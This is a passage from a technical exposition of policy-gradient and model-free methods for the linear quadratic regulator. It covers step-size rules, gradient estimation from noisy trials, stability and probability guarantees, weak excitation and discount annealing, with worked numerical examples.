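An algorithm can avoid computing L by testing step sizes. A *backtracking line search* begins with a long trial step and shortens it by a fixed factor until the cost falls enough. The usual test, the Armijo rule, accepts η when

J(K − η∇J(K)) ≤ J(K) − τη‖∇J(K)‖²

for a chosen τ between 0 and 1. The descent inequality guarantees that any step up to 2(1 − τ)/L passes, so the search ends after finitely many trials and never has to go far below that value.

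Starting from k = 0.317 with τ = 0.1, the search first tries η = 0.06 and halves it after each rejection. The first trial is unstable. At η = 0.03 the cost would fall to 3.23, but the rule allows at most 0.84 for a step that long, so the search rejects it. At η = 0.015 the cost is 1.97 and the rule allows up to 2.92, so the search accepts the step. The accepted step is about five times the guaranteed limit 2/L, and the algorithm finds it without using L.

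Teng, Wang and Gao (2026), in *Exact Variance of Random Return in Distributional LQR*, use this method to seek a controller whose cost is both low on average and predictable. They minimise the mean of the total discounted cost plus a multiple of its variance. This objective can stay finite at the edge of the stabilising set, so they add a term that goes to infinity there. They prove that all iterates stay in the sublevel set of the starting controller and that the accepted step sizes do not shrink to zero. The gradient tends to zero, but gradient dominance fails for this objective, so the limit may be a stationary point that is not the best controller.

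Each trial step requires solving three more Lyapunov equations, which takes little computation. But the program must check each trial gain for stability, because an unstable gain can pass the Armijo test. In the example, the Lyapunov formula gives −9.1 for the unstable gain at η = 0.06, which would pass easily.

### Sublevel sets in several pieces

A line search checks only the endpoint of an update. This is harmless for a single LQR problem, because the sublevel set is connected and contains one minimum. *Gain scheduling*, which blends several gains as operating conditions vary, is different because the algorithm minimises the weighted sum of the costs of a family of plants, such as an aircraft at different airspeeds.

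The two-plant example of Shakeri and colleagues has two state variables and one input, which pushes in opposite directions in the two plants. A single gain controls both. The cost has its global minimum of 113.51 near K = (−0.658, 0.136) and a second minimum of 116.83 near the mirror image of that gain. At cost levels between 116.83 and 153.16, the sublevel set consists of two separate pieces, one around each minimum. Gradient descent started in the piece around the second minimum ends about 3% above the best cost. An update that is too large could also move a controller from the piece around the global minimum into the other one, and a proof of convergence to the global minimum would then no longer apply.

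Shakeri and colleagues therefore limit the fixed step size to the smallest of three numbers:

- 1/L, so that the cost falls, where L is valid on the piece and a margin of width ε around it;
- ε/G, so that an update stays within that margin, where G is the largest gradient on the piece;
- d/(2G), so that an update covers at most half the distance d to the nearest other piece.

The third limit is convenient but not necessary. Under the first two, the cost does not rise anywhere along the segment from the old policy to the new one, so the whole segment lies in the sublevel set and cannot reach another connected piece of it. Only a method that ignores the points in between, such as a line search, needs a separate rule against jumping to another piece.

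The distance d is at least 2(c† − c)/G(c†), where c† is the lowest cost at which the pieces meet and G(c†) is the bound on the gradient at that level. This follows because the cost along a straight line from one piece to another must rise from c to at least c† and fall back again, with a slope of at most G(c†). Using the bound requires knowing c†, which Shakeri and colleagues compute only for the two-plant example. They leave open how to find a safe lower estimate of c† without first finding the best gain.

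A second minimum also rules out gradient dominance over the whole stabilising set, because the gradient at that minimum is zero but the cost is not the lowest. Shakeri and colleagues instead use a ratio that compares the state covariances under the current gains with those under the best ones. If the ratio stays below a fixed number less than 1 throughout a piece, gradient descent converges linearly to the best schedule. On a model of an aircraft wing section with 14 states, the condition fails at costs above 1.37 times the minimum. Gradient descent started at twice the minimum still converged, so the condition is stricter than convergence requires.

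A workable step can be very short. Shakeri and colleagues used the largest power of two that never raised the cost in 200 test updates, which was 0.000000015 for the wing and about 0.008 for a simple two-state family. The curvature at the wing's minimum alone would have allowed a step about twenty times longer. This curvature varies by a factor of 360 between directions, so a step short enough for the steepest direction makes very slow progress along the flattest. After 4,000 updates, the normalised gap to the lowest cost had fallen to 0.000082.

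## Policy updates estimated from noisy trials

All the step rules so far use the exact gradient ∇J, which depends on A and B. When A and B are unknown, an algorithm can still run a controller on the plant and add up the penalties. *Model-free* methods adjust K from such trials without building a model of the plant.

The descent argument for exact gradients does not cover the hazards of estimating the gradient from trials. Each trial gives the cost of only one gain, so the algorithm has to run nearby gains to estimate how the cost changes, and some of these may be unstable. Each trial also has to stop after finitely many steps, possibly before most of the cost has appeared. The error in the resulting estimate can push the next gain out of the sublevel set.

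### Estimating a gradient from costs

Fazel and colleagues use the following procedure for each update:

1. Draw a random matrix U with the same shape as K and a fixed length α (its Frobenius norm).
2. Draw a random start state, run the gain K + U for ℓ steps and add up the penalties. Call the total Ĵ.
3. Repeat this m times and average (D/α²)·Ĵ·U over the trials, where D is the number of entries in K. The average is the gradient estimate G.
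4. Update the gain to K − ηG.

Perturbations that led to a high cost get a large weight in the average, so the update moves away from them. Optimisers call such an estimate *zeroth-order*, because it uses values of the cost and no derivatives. (Fazel and colleagues write d for D, the same letter as for the number of state variables, but their derivation needs the number of entries in K.)

With unlimited trials of unlimited length, G equals the gradient of a smoothed cost, which is the average of J over all gains within a distance α of K. If the controller has a single gain k, this gradient is the difference quotient (J(k + α) − J(k − α))/(2α). Gaussian perturbations are more common in practice, but they have no maximum size, so some would make the loop unstable and the smoothed cost would be infinite.

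In the one-variable example at k = 0.317, with α = 0.02 and start states of 1 or −1, the cost is 4.37 at gain k + α and 5.90 at k − α. A single trial therefore gives a slope estimate of either +218 or −295. The average of the two is −38.4, close to the true slope of −37.2, but each estimate is six to eight times the size of the slope, and half of them have the wrong sign. The spread is this large because each trial divides the whole cost by α, while the slope depends only on the small difference between the two costs. A smaller α reduces the bias but increases the spread. At α = 0.02, averaging about 4,800 trials reduces the standard error to a tenth of the slope.

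Running both K + U and K − U from the same start state gives a much better estimate. *Derivative-Free Methods for Policy Optimization* (Malik, Pananjady and colleagues, 2018) analyses this *two-point* estimate alongside the *one-point* estimate above. The two-point estimate replaces Ĵ with half the difference between the two costs, so most of the cost cancels. In the example, it is always −38.4, whichever sign the perturbation has. With several state variables, some noise remains because a change in gain that lowers the cost from one start state can raise it from another.

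### Unstable test controllers

Suppose the algorithm uses α = 0.15 at k = 0.317. The current gain is stabilising, but the test gain k − α = 0.167 has a closed-loop factor of 1.033, so deviations grow by 3.3% per step during the trial. A proof that all iterates are stabilising is therefore not enough for a physical machine, because the tests must not damage it either.

The distance formula from the previous section sets a safe perturbation radius. At k = 0.317, it allows perturbations of up to 0.027. Fazel and colleagues also choose α small enough that no test gain has more than twice the cost of the current gain, which in the example means α ≤ 0.062. Tests need the most care at the start of a run, when the cost is highest. At the best gain, the distance formula allows perturbations of up to 0.091.

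Another common estimator, REINFORCE, adds random noise to the inputs rather than to the gain K. Every trial uses the current gain, so no trial is unstable if that gain is stabilising, although the noise still disturbs the machine. Fazel and colleagues consider it plausible that REINFORCE has the lower variance, but they perturb the gain because correlations within a trajectory make REINFORCE harder to analyse.

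### Trials that end too early

If a trial of the unstable gain 0.167 starts at x = 1 and stops after four steps, the recorded cost is 4.55. This is less than 5, the true cost of the stabilising gain that the algorithm perturbed. After 20 steps the recorded cost is 40.9, and it keeps growing.

The same problem affects the gradient estimate. Comparing 0.167 with the test gain on the other side, 0.467, gives a slope of −7.1 from four-step trials and −128 from 20-step trials. Neither is close to −37.2, and longer trials don't help because one of the two gains has an infinite true cost.

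Very short trials can reverse the direction of the update. A one-step trial records 1 + k², which is lowest at k = 0, so an algorithm that minimised it would lower the gain from 0.317 into the unstable region.

For a stabilising gain, the cost bound also limits how much a trial can miss. Li and Xie (2026), in *(Cheap) Stochastic Policy Gradient Converges with High Probability for Linear Quadratic Regulator*, show that if Σ0 is the identity and J(K) ≤ c, a trial of ℓ steps misses at most

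(1 − q/c)^ℓ · c · ‖x(0)‖².

The factor 1 − q/c is the earlier bound on the squared spectral radius with s = 1. The missing part therefore shrinks geometrically, and the trial length only has to grow with the logarithm of the accuracy. At k = 0.317, starting from x(0) = 1, it takes 19 steps to bring the error down to at most 0.05, and this formula gives 21. The formula of Fazel and colleagues gives about 550, because its trial length grows in proportion to the accuracy.

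### Updates that leave the sublevel set

A wrong estimate can move the current gain to an unstable value even if all the tests were safe. For example, with one-point estimates at α = 0.02 and a step size of 0.001, well below the exact limit of 0.0031, an estimate of +218 moves k from 0.317 to 0.099. This happens with probability one half at the first update.

A smaller step removes the immediate danger, but several errors can still add up. At η = 0.0001, each positive perturbation lowers the gain k slightly, which raises the cost and makes the next wrong estimate larger. Four positive perturbations in a row take k through 0.295, 0.270 and 0.238 to 0.191, which is unstable. A run begins this way with probability 1/16. At a tenth of this step size, reaching instability would take more than 30 in a row.

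An algorithm can limit the damage from noisy estimates by averaging many trials per update, or by taking very small steps so that errors cancel over many updates. Fazel and colleagues rely on averaging. Malik and colleagues prove that small steps can suffice, as do Li and Xie.

### Making every estimate accurate

Fazel and colleagues compare the noisy update with the exact update from the same gain. Gradient dominance gives a lower bound on how much the exact update reduces the cost. They require an estimate accurate enough that its error cancels at most half of that reduction. The cost then falls at every update, at no less than half the rate guaranteed for exact updates, until it is within a chosen ε of the minimum. Up to that point, every iterate stays in the starting controller's sublevel set, and every test gain has at most twice the starting controller's cost.

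This accuracy requires many trials. If e is the allowed error in the gradient, the number of trials per update grows as (D·J(K)/(e·α))², apart from a further factor of D and a logarithm. Both e and α must shrink in proportion to ε, so the number of trials grows as 1/ε⁴. The proof states only that the number is polynomial, but Malik and colleagues read the same exponent from it. They later improve the bound for this algorithm to about 1/ε².

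Any single estimate can still miss its target by chance. Fazel and colleagues add up the probabilities of a miss over the whole run and show that the run succeeds with probability above 1 − e^(−d), where d is the number of state variables. This bound is 95% for three state variables and more than 99.9999% for fourteen, but 63% for the one-variable plant. The bound is lower for small plants because the theorem ties the number of trials to the dimension, not because small plants are inherently riskier. An engineer could lower the risk by running more trials.

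### Allowing poor estimates in a larger set

Malik and colleagues update the gain K after a single one-point or two-point estimate, so they can't require the cost to fall every time. They allow it to rise as long as the *cost gap* J(K) − J(K\*) is no more than ten times the starting controller's.

In the example, the starting gap is 5 − 1.952 = 3.048, so the larger set contains all gains with cost up to about 32.4, which range from 0.216 to 2.112. The slowest closed loop in the set has a factor of 0.984 and takes 42 steps to halve a deviation. The largest curvature is about 241,000, compared with 652 at cost level 5, so even the limit on an exact step is about 370 times smaller.

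On average, each update shrinks the cost gap by a small fraction, while the noise and bias of the estimate add a small amount to it. In their proof, Malik and colleagues follow the gap until it first exceeds ten times its starting value and freeze it there, so infinite costs after that point can't enter the averages.

A nonnegative quantity that never rises on average has probability at most 1/10 of reaching ten times its starting value (Doob's maximal inequality). The allowance for noise over the whole run at most doubles the effective starting value, so the probability of leaving the set is below 1/5. The probability that the gain is still in the set but the final gap misses the target ε is at most 1/20. The algorithm therefore succeeds with probability above 3/4.

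Malik and colleagues say that different constants would improve the 3/4. With this argument, however, cutting the probability of leaving the set to 1 in 1,000 by enlarging the set alone would require allowing gaps 2,000 times the starting gap. Since the curvature grows roughly as the cube of the cost, the allowed step would become tiny.

The number of trials grows as 1/ε² for one-point estimates and as 1/ε for two-point estimates, up to logarithms. One-point estimates need more trials because their noise stays the same near the best gain while the slope shrinks to zero. The noise of a two-point estimate doesn't grow as α shrinks, so the algorithm can take larger steps.

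In simulations, Malik and colleagues also average several estimates per update and look for the largest step size that still converges. This step size rises with the number of estimates and then levels off, because larger steps would make the loop unstable. Beyond that point, averaging more estimates uses more trials without speeding up learning.

### The containment argument of Li and Xie

Li and Xie keep the two-point estimate but make a high success probability much easier to achieve. Each update uses only two trials, one with K + U and one with K − U, both from the same start state. The trial length grows only logarithmically with the required accuracy.

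The main difficulty is circular. An estimate has a bounded error only if the current cost is bounded, and the current cost is bounded only if the earlier estimates were good. Induction resolves this when the gradient is exact, because the cost then falls at every update. When each update is estimated from two trials, the cost falls only on average, and any single update may raise it. Li and Xie note that some earlier analyses assumed that every iterate was uniformly stable, which is what needs to be proved.

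We write g_n for the cost gap of the gain K_n and G_n for the gradient estimate at that gain. We choose limits Δ_0, Δ_1, Δ_2, … for the gaps and a limit M for the size of the estimates.

1. **Define the good event.** Let E_n be the event that g_0, …, g_n all stayed within their limits and that the estimates G_0, …, G_(n−1) were no larger than M.
2. **Define an auxiliary sequence.** Set Y_0 = g_0. Afterwards, let Y_(n+1) equal the true gap g_(n+1) if E_n occurred and G_n was no larger than M. Otherwise set Y_(n+1) to zero. After a failure, the sequence stays at zero for the rest of the run.
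3. **Bound one update.** If Y_(n+1) has not been set to zero, K_n had a bounded cost and the step was short enough to end at a stabilising gain. The descent inequality therefore applies. Together with gradient dominance it gives Y_(n+1) ≤ (1 − 2μη_n)·Y_n + η_n·Z_n + (L/2)·η_n²·M², where Z_n is the inner product of the true gradient with the estimation error, also set to zero after a failure. If Y_(n+1) has been set to zero, the inequality still holds.
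4. **Add up the noise.** The terms Z_n are always bounded, and apart from a small bias they average to zero given the past. Azuma's inequality limits how far a sum of such terms can drift. With probability at least 1 − δ, the drift stays below a constant times √(log(1/δ)) times the root of the summed squares of the individual bounds. With suitable steps, Y_n then stays within Δ_n throughout the run.
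5. **Return to the true gap.** Suppose that Y has matched the true gap up to update n. Since Y_n is within its limit, so is g_n, and E_n has occurred. If the estimate G_n is also no larger than M, Y_(n+1) is again the true gap. By induction, the two sequences agree for the whole run.

The last step works because setting Y to zero after a failure cannot hide the first failure. Y_(n+1) is set to zero only if a gap up to g_n exceeded its limit, so if g_(n+1) is the first to exceed its limit, it still appears in Y_(n+1). The bound from step 4 rules out such a value, so no gap exceeds its limit on these runs.

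This removes the circularity because the noise bound in step 4 applies to an auxiliary sequence that is finite by construction, even on runs where the real controller becomes unstable. Li and Xie derive the stability of the real controllers only afterwards. Doob's inequality uses only the average behaviour of the gap, while Azuma's also uses the small size of each change. Because each change is small, a large drift requires many errors in the same direction, which is exponentially unlikely.

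Li and Xie first prove that the gap shrinks as 1/√T after T updates, while staying within four times its starting value. They then improve the rate to 1/T. The noise term Z_n contains the true gradient, which gets smaller as the gain improves, so they let the limits Δ_n decrease as well. The gap then stays within six times its starting value, and the step sizes fall in proportion to 1/(N + n) for a large constant N.

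With Li and Xie's two-point estimate, the final gap is at most ε and every iterate is stabilising with probability at least 1 − 2Tδ. The perturbations are small enough that the test gains are stabilising too. The total number of interactions, counting each state transition as one, grows as 1/ε times a power of log(1/ε) and log(1/δ). Li and Xie believe this is the first such guarantee for LQR with so few interactions per update.

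The proof uses only smoothness on sublevel sets, gradient dominance and bounds on the estimates, so it could cover other control problems whose costs have these properties.

### The guarantees side by side

All of these results need an initial gain that stabilises the plant, a full-rank Σ0, bounded initial states and a way to reset the plant to an initial state.

| Result | Data per update | Total data for a gap of ε | Probability of success | Further conditions |
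|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fazel and colleagues | Many one-point trials | Polynomial in 1/ε; about 1/ε⁴ trials in the original analysis | Above 1 − e^(−d) | No noise during a trial |
| Malik and colleagues, one-point | One trial | About 1/ε² trials | Above 3/4 | Full infinite cost observed; random disturbances allowed if the cost is discounted |
| Malik and colleagues, two-point | Two trials | About 1/ε trials | Above 3/4 | Full infinite cost observed; same start state for both trials; no noise during a trial |
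| Li and Xie | Two short trials | About 1/ε state transitions | At least 1 − 2Tδ, with logarithmic dependence on 1/δ | Same start state for both trials; no noise during a trial |

Some rows count trials and others count state transitions, of which each trial contains many. Malik and colleagues point out that, for a stabilising gain, the two counts differ by a logarithmic factor, because a truncated cost converges geometrically to the full one. Discounting is a more serious problem, because a bounded discounted cost doesn't by itself prove stability.

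### What "with high probability" permits

The probability in these theorems applies to a whole learning run, including its random start states and perturbations. With a containment probability of 4/5, one run in five may leave the set. If an engineer trains ten machines separately, the guaranteed probability that all ten stay inside is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. The true probability may be much higher, because the theorem gives only a lower bound. The loop doesn't become unstable as soon as a run leaves the set, but the proof guarantees nothing after that.

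A bad update may break the machine, leaving no later data to correct a rare bad estimate as there would be in ordinary statistics. The failure probability must therefore be very small, which makes the logarithmic dependence on 1/δ valuable. Reducing the total failure probability over a million updates from 1 in 100 to 1 in a million requires reducing δ from 5 × 10⁻⁹ to 5 × 10⁻¹³, but log(1/δ) rises only from 19 to 28.

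These probabilities also assume that the mathematical model is right. A failure probability of one in a million doesn't include the chance that a bearing wears out or that a start state exceeds the assumed bound.

### Constants the operator may not know

The formulas for the step size and the perturbation radius contain the sizes of A and B, the curvature of the cost, and the state covariance under the best gain, none of which a model-free algorithm has at the start. An operator can replace some of them with safe bounds. For example, the largest eigenvalue of the best gain's state covariance is at most J(K₀)/q, where K₀ is the first gain, and trials can estimate J(K₀). In the one-variable example this bound is 5, while the true value is 1.2. The sizes of A and B require prior knowledge of the plant. Every cautious bound makes the steps smaller.

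Even with the true constants, the guarantees are far from practical. For the one-variable plant, starting at cost 5 and aiming for a gap of 0.01, the formulas of Li and Xie require more than 10¹⁷ updates, while exact gradient descent at η = 1/L takes about 130. Their theorem describes how the data requirement grows with 1/ε and 1/δ, but an engineer would still have to choose the step size by experiment or simulation. Malik and colleagues also find that their own bounds are loose. In their simulations, the number of trials grew only as about the square of the starting cost, much more slowly than the theory allows.

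In the same example, Li and Xie's formula also sets the perturbation radius below 10⁻¹⁰. The two-point estimate divides the difference between two costs by twice this radius, so an error of one millionth in either cost changes the slope estimate by at least 5,000. The proof can use such a small radius because it assumes that the plant moves without noise, the costs are exact and both trials start from exactly the same state. A simulator roughly meets these conditions, but a machine with real sensors does not. *On the Robustness of Derivative-free Methods for Linear Quadratic Regulator* (2025) studies how perturbations affect methods of this kind.

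In a noiseless setting like this, the operator may not need a model-free method. Li and Xie note that a fixed number of noiseless transitions determines A and B exactly, if the states and inputs vary enough. For the one-variable plant, two transitions with different ratios of input to state are enough, and the Riccati equation then gives the best gain. They leave open whether a model-free method can reduce its data requirement below 1/ε. They argue for such methods because each update takes little computation and updates can begin after very little data. Malik and colleagues restrict their algorithm to observed costs to study learning without a model, but say that a model-based method would be preferable in practice whenever the sequence of states is available.

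## Costs that stay finite when stability is lost

The guarantees so far depend on every unstable loop having an infinite cost. But an unstable loop can have a finite cost if the start states don't cover every direction of the state space, if a discount factor shrinks later penalties, or if the controller has a memory that can grow without raising the cost. An algorithm can then lower the cost at every update and still approach instability or end with an unstable controller.

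### A direction without excitation

A system made of two separate copies of the one-variable plant, each with its own motor and gain (k₁ and k₂), can be unstable and still have a finite cost. If every trial starts with the second state at zero, that state stays at zero, so the cost depends only on k₁. With k₁ = 0.794 and k₂ = 0, the cost is 1.952, the lowest possible, yet any disturbance to the second state, however small, grows by 20% per step. The full-rank proof gives no bound here because the smallest eigenvalue s of the initial-state covariance is zero.

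Exact gradient descent does not destabilise the system in this example, because the slope of the cost in k₂ is zero and so k₂ never changes. But a one-point gradient estimate multiplies the whole cost by a random perturbation of both gains, so k₂ takes a random step at every update. Near the best k₁, with perturbations of length 0.02 and η = 0.00001, these steps are typically 0.0014 in size. The updates push k₁ back towards 0.794 but do not correct the drift in k₂. Starting from 1.2, k₂ leaves the stabilising interval after about half a million updates on average.

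### Exact gradients can lead to the edge

If the states interact, even the exact gradient can drive a controller to the edge of the stabilising set. Liu (2026), in *Boundary Collisions and Weak Excitation in LQR Policy-Gradient Flows*, proves this for continuous-time plants, where a loop is stable if every eigenvalue of F has a negative real part. The *stability margin* m is the distance from the imaginary axis to the nearest eigenvalue, and the slowest part of a deviation decays as e^(−mt).

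Liu studies *gradient flow*, which is gradient descent in the limit of infinitely short steps. The gain moves continuously in the direction −∇J, and *optimisation time* measures the progress of this motion, not time on the plant. A flow cannot jump over a cost barrier, so step size does not affect what follows.

Liu's main example has two state variables and one input:

dx₁/dt = −x₁ + 5√3·x₂

dx₂/dt = √14·x₂ + u, with u = −k₁x₁ − k₂x₂.

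The first variable, x₁, decays on its own, but the second, x₂, drives it strongly, with a coefficient of 5√3 (about 8.66). The second variable grows on its own at a rate of about 3.74, and the motor acts on it. Q and R equal the identity. Across the start states, x₁ has variance 1 and x₂ is always zero.

The loop is stable when k₂ exceeds √14 − 1 and the quantity

Y = 5√3·k₁ + k₂ − √14

is positive. Near the gain (0, √14), which lies on the edge, the margin is almost equal to Y. Rewriting Liu's cost formula in these terms gives

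J = ½ + (k₁² − 5√3·k₁ + 90k₁²/Y) / (2(1 + k₂ − √14)).

The term −5√3·k₁ lowers the cost when k₁ is positive, because such a gain pushes x₂ below zero while x₁ is above zero, and the coupling then brings x₁ down faster. The term 90k₁²/Y comes from the *critical mode*, the slow motion that stops decaying at the edge of the stability region. If k₁ is fixed at a nonzero value, this term creates a barrier by growing without bound as Y approaches zero. The barrier depends on k₁ because a deviation in x₁ reaches x₂ only through k₁. If k₁ shrinks in proportion to Y, so does the excitation of the critical mode. The cost of that mode is the squared excitation divided by Y, so it also goes to zero.

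The flow keeps to exactly this proportion. Liu shows that the ratio k₁/Y has an attracting value of 1/(4√3), about 0.144, where the margin falls at a rate of 3.75 per unit of optimisation time. This rate doesn't drop near the edge, so the controller loses the last 0.01 of margin in less than 0.003 units of time. The following gains lie on the line that the colliding trajectories approach.

| k₁ | k₂ | Stability margin | Cost J | Cost from x₁ = 0, x₂ = 1 |
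|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0144 | 3.7167 | 0.116 | 0.532 | 473 |
| 0.00144 | 3.7392 | 0.0101 | 0.5031 | 4,520 |
| 0.000144 | 3.7414 | 0.00100 | 0.5003 | 45,000 |

The cost falls smoothly to 0.5 while the cost from the missing start direction grows without limit. The LQR optimum, near (0.528, 8.66), has a lower cost of 0.361 from the same start states, but the flow never gets there because it reaches the edge of the stability region first.

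Some starts near the edge avoid a collision. According to Liu's formulas, a ratio k₁/Y above about 0.130 moves towards 0.144 if the gain is close enough to the edge, while a ratio below 0.130 moves towards 0.067, where the margin grows again. One controller can therefore end in a collision while another with similar gains and costs regains its margin.

Finite updates would move the gain out of the stability region. The true cost there is infinite, but a trial might not show it. At k₁ = −0.00144 and k₂ = 3.7442, the unstable motion starts very small and grows by about 1% per unit of time. A trial that stops after 20 time units records a cost of 0.510, which looks like a slight deterioration.

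Liu's general theorem covers systems with two or more state variables, any number of inputs, and any nonzero covariance rank below the number of state variables. For each combination, some controllable plants have an open set of starting gains from which the flow collides with the edge. The collisions persist under small changes to the plant, the penalties and the excited directions as long as the covariance keeps its rank, so they don't depend on finely tuned values. The theorem doesn't establish how common such plants are in practice.

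Liu shows that checking whether the recorded states cover every direction, even if the start states don't, is not a sufficient safeguard, because the check can pass at every moment before the collision. In a coupled example with three state variables, the margin falls from 0.0114 to 0.000001 while the cost goes from 0.7036 to 0.7000. As this happens, the covariance of the state, accumulated over the whole response, keeps its full rank. Its smallest eigenvalue is always about 0.0105 times the margin, so it reaches zero only at the edge. A useful check would therefore have to require that eigenvalue to stay above a fixed positive limit.

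### A little excitation in the missing direction

The remedy is to also vary the start states in the directions that their covariance Σ0 misses. Liu replaces Σ0 with Σ0 + εH, where ε is the strength of the added excitation and H is a fixed matrix that covers those directions. For any positive ε, the new covariance has full rank, so the cost is coercive again and the flow converges to the best gain.

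How close it comes to the edge on the way is a separate matter. The continuous-time counterpart of the earlier bound is

J ≥ s·q/(2m), or m ≥ s·q/(2c) for every gain with cost at most c.

Since s is at most proportional to ε, the margin this guarantees shrinks at least as fast as ε. Liu proves that the smallest margin along a trajectory that would otherwise hit the edge is of order √ε, which is far larger when ε is small. The added excitation adds a cost proportional to ε/m, where m is the margin, and the slope of this cost pushes the gain away from the edge with a strength proportional to ε/m². The gain's motion toward the edge has bounded speed, so the push balances it at a margin proportional to √ε.

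If H is the projection onto a single missing direction, ε is the variance added to the start state in that direction, and √ε is the standard deviation. In Liu's simulations with three and five state variables, the smallest margin was about 22.5 times √ε for ε between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻¹⁰. For example, when the start state had a standard deviation of 0.001 in the missing direction and 1 in the others, the smallest margin was about 0.023. At ε = 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻⁵, the smallest margin was that of the starting gain.

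The results differ in how much of the trajectory they cover:

- **Close to a collision point:** Liu proves both an upper and a lower bound of order √ε for any plant with an attracting direction of the kind above. They hold from the start near the collision point until the gain first leaves a neighbourhood of it. The margin could later become smaller somewhere else.
- **Over the whole trajectory:** The bounds require a single input and a covariance that misses exactly one direction. The input must act on that direction, and the gain that holds the state's component along it constant must leave the excited states stable. All low-margin gains with bounded cost then lie near that one gain, so the flow can't approach the edge anywhere else. The lower bound holds from every stabilising start, and the upper bound applies if the flow without added excitation would collide in the same way.

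The two-variable plant meets the conditions for the whole-trajectory result. In Liu's simulation with ε = 10⁻⁷ in x₂, the margin falls to a minimum of 0.00716 before rising again. At that point a unit deviation in x₂ has a cost of about 6,300, so an unexpected push during learning is still dangerous for the machine, even though the run ends with the best controller.

At the closest approach, the added excitation also contributes only about 0.0006 to a total cost of roughly 0.5. Exact gradients include this contribution, but an estimate from noisy trials could easily miss it. An engineer who relies on trials should therefore excite the missing direction much more strongly than Liu's theorem requires.

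### Discounted costs

Discounting weakens the link between cost and stability in every direction of the state space. A discount factor γ multiplies the penalty at step t by γ^t. Theorists often need discounting when random disturbances push the plant at every step, because the undiscounted sum would then be infinite for every controller.

*Stabilizing Dynamical Systems via Policy Gradient Methods* (Perdomo, Umenberger and Simchowitz, 2021) uses the standard equivalence between discounting a linear plant's cost by γ and multiplying A and B by √γ while leaving the cost undiscounted. If the start states cover every direction, the discounted cost is therefore finite exactly when √γ·ρ(F) is below 1. The discounted cost is still a barrier, but at ρ(F) = 1/√γ, which is outside the stabilising set.

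In the one-variable example the discounted cost is

J(k) = (1 + k²) / (1 − γ(1.2 − k)²).

With γ = 0.6 and k = 0, the discounted cost is 1/(1 − 0.864), or about 7.35, even though the state grows by a factor of 1.2 at every step. The penalty grows by a factor of 1.44 per step, but discounting multiplies it by 0.6 per step, so each term of the sum is 0.864 times the one before.

| Discount factor γ | Gains with finite cost | Best gain | Closed-loop factor at the best gain |
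|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −1.96 to 4.36 | 0.124 | 1.076 |
| 0.3 | −0.63 to 3.03 | 0.361 | 0.839 |
| 0.6 | −0.09 to 2.49 | 0.612 | 0.588 |
| 1 | 0.2 to 2.2 | 0.794 | 0.406 |

At γ = 0.6, the best gain stabilises the plant even though the cost doesn't require it. At γ = 0.1, the best gain leaves the plant unstable, because later growth adds so little to the cost that it is better to reduce control effort now. This happens for every γ below about 0.161 with this plant.

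A bound on the discounted cost can still prove stability if the bound is low enough. At an unstable gain, each step's expected penalty is at least s·q before discounting, so the total is at least

s·q·(1 + γ + γ² + …) = s·q/(1 − γ).

Every gain with a cost below this value is therefore stabilising. Put the other way round, the sublevel set at level c contains only stabilising gains if

γ > 1 − s·q/c.

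Neshaei Moghaddam, Olshevsky and Gharesifard (2024), in *Sample Complexity of the Linear Quadratic Regulator*, prove this for start states with identity covariance. They also bound the spectral radius. In the notation used here, their bound is ρ² ≤ (1 − s·q/c)/γ, which reduces to the earlier bound when γ = 1.

For the one-variable plant at γ = 0.6, the threshold s·q/(1 − γ) is 2.5. This is close to the true limit of 2.6, the discounted cost of the gain at the lower edge of the stabilising interval, k = 0.2. A sublevel set at 2.5 is safe, and it contains useful controllers because the best discounted cost is 1.73. It excludes the gain k = 0, which has a cost of 7.35. A sublevel set at level 5 would need a γ above 0.8.

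An algorithm that allows the cost to rise during learning needs a discount factor closer to 1. Neshaei Moghaddam and colleagues allow a gap of up to ten times the starting controller's discounted cost, and their condition is

γ > 1 − q/(11·J(K₀)),

where J(K₀) is the undiscounted cost of the first gain. For a start at cost 5 this means γ above 0.982. The quantity 1/(1 − γ) is roughly the number of steps that the discounted cost looks ahead, so γ = 0.6 corresponds to 2.5 steps and 0.982 to about 55. Checking the condition requires an upper bound on an undiscounted cost, so an engineer can't verify it from discounted costs alone.

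A larger γ also makes learning harder. Neshaei Moghaddam and colleagues estimate the gradient by adding noise to the input at one randomly chosen step of a trial, and their bound on the size of the estimate grows in proportion to 1/(1 − γ). Their method reaches a cost gap of ε after a number of updates that grows roughly as 1/ε, and it doesn't need two trials from the same start state. It succeeds with probability at least 4/5 − δT for T updates. The δT term can be made small, but the guaranteed probability can't exceed 4/5.

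### Finding a first controller by raising the discount factor

If the discount factor is small enough, the first controller does not need to stabilise the plant. When γ is below 1/ρ(A)², even K = 0, a controller that does nothing, has a finite cost. For the one-variable plant, this holds for any γ below 0.694.

Solving a single discounted problem does not guarantee a stabilizing controller. Perdomo and colleagues consider a plant with two state variables, one of which doubles at every step without control. They prove that for every choice of penalties and every discount factor low enough to give K = 0 a finite cost, there is a controllable version of this plant that the optimal discounted controller leaves unstable. Changing the penalties therefore can't replace raising the discount factor.

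Their method, *discount annealing*, solves a sequence of problems instead. It uses Q and R equal to the identity and proceeds as follows.

1. Choose γ below 1/ρ(A)² and start with K = 0.
2. Run policy gradient from the current gain until its discounted cost is within d of the minimum, where d is the number of state variables.
3. Keep this gain and search for a larger γ, no higher than 1, at which its cost is between 2.5 and 8 times its cost at the old γ.
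4. Return to step 2 with the new γ. Once γ has reached 1, run policy gradient one last time and stop.

The limits 2.5 and 8 are convenient choices. The upper limit keeps the next problem's starting cost moderate, and the lower one ensures that γ makes progress.

Suppose the one-variable run begins at γ = 0.1 and optimises fully at each value of γ. The first optimum, k = 0.124, still leaves the plant unstable. With k held at that value, raising γ to 0.6 increases the cost from 1.15 to 3.33, a factor of 2.9, which the rule permits. The optimum at γ = 0.6 is k = 0.612, which stabilises the plant. With this k, the cost rises only slightly, from 1.73 at γ = 0.6 to 2.10 at γ = 1, so the run can go straight to γ = 1 and finish at k = 0.794.

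The method works because a nearly optimal controller for one discount factor always has a finite cost at a slightly larger one. If P is the controller's discounted cost matrix, Perdomo and colleagues show that multiplying γ by (1 + 1/(8‖P‖⁴))² at most doubles the cost. The best discounted cost never exceeds the best undiscounted cost, J\*, so ‖P‖ stays bounded in every round and γ grows by at least a fixed factor. The number of rounds is therefore at most about

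64·(J\*)⁴·log(1/γ₀),

where γ₀ is the first discount factor. For the run above this comes to about 2,140 rounds, but two increases were enough.

For a linear plant, the final controller satisfies

‖x(t)‖ ≤ √(2J\*) · e^(−t/(4J\*)) · ‖x(0)‖.

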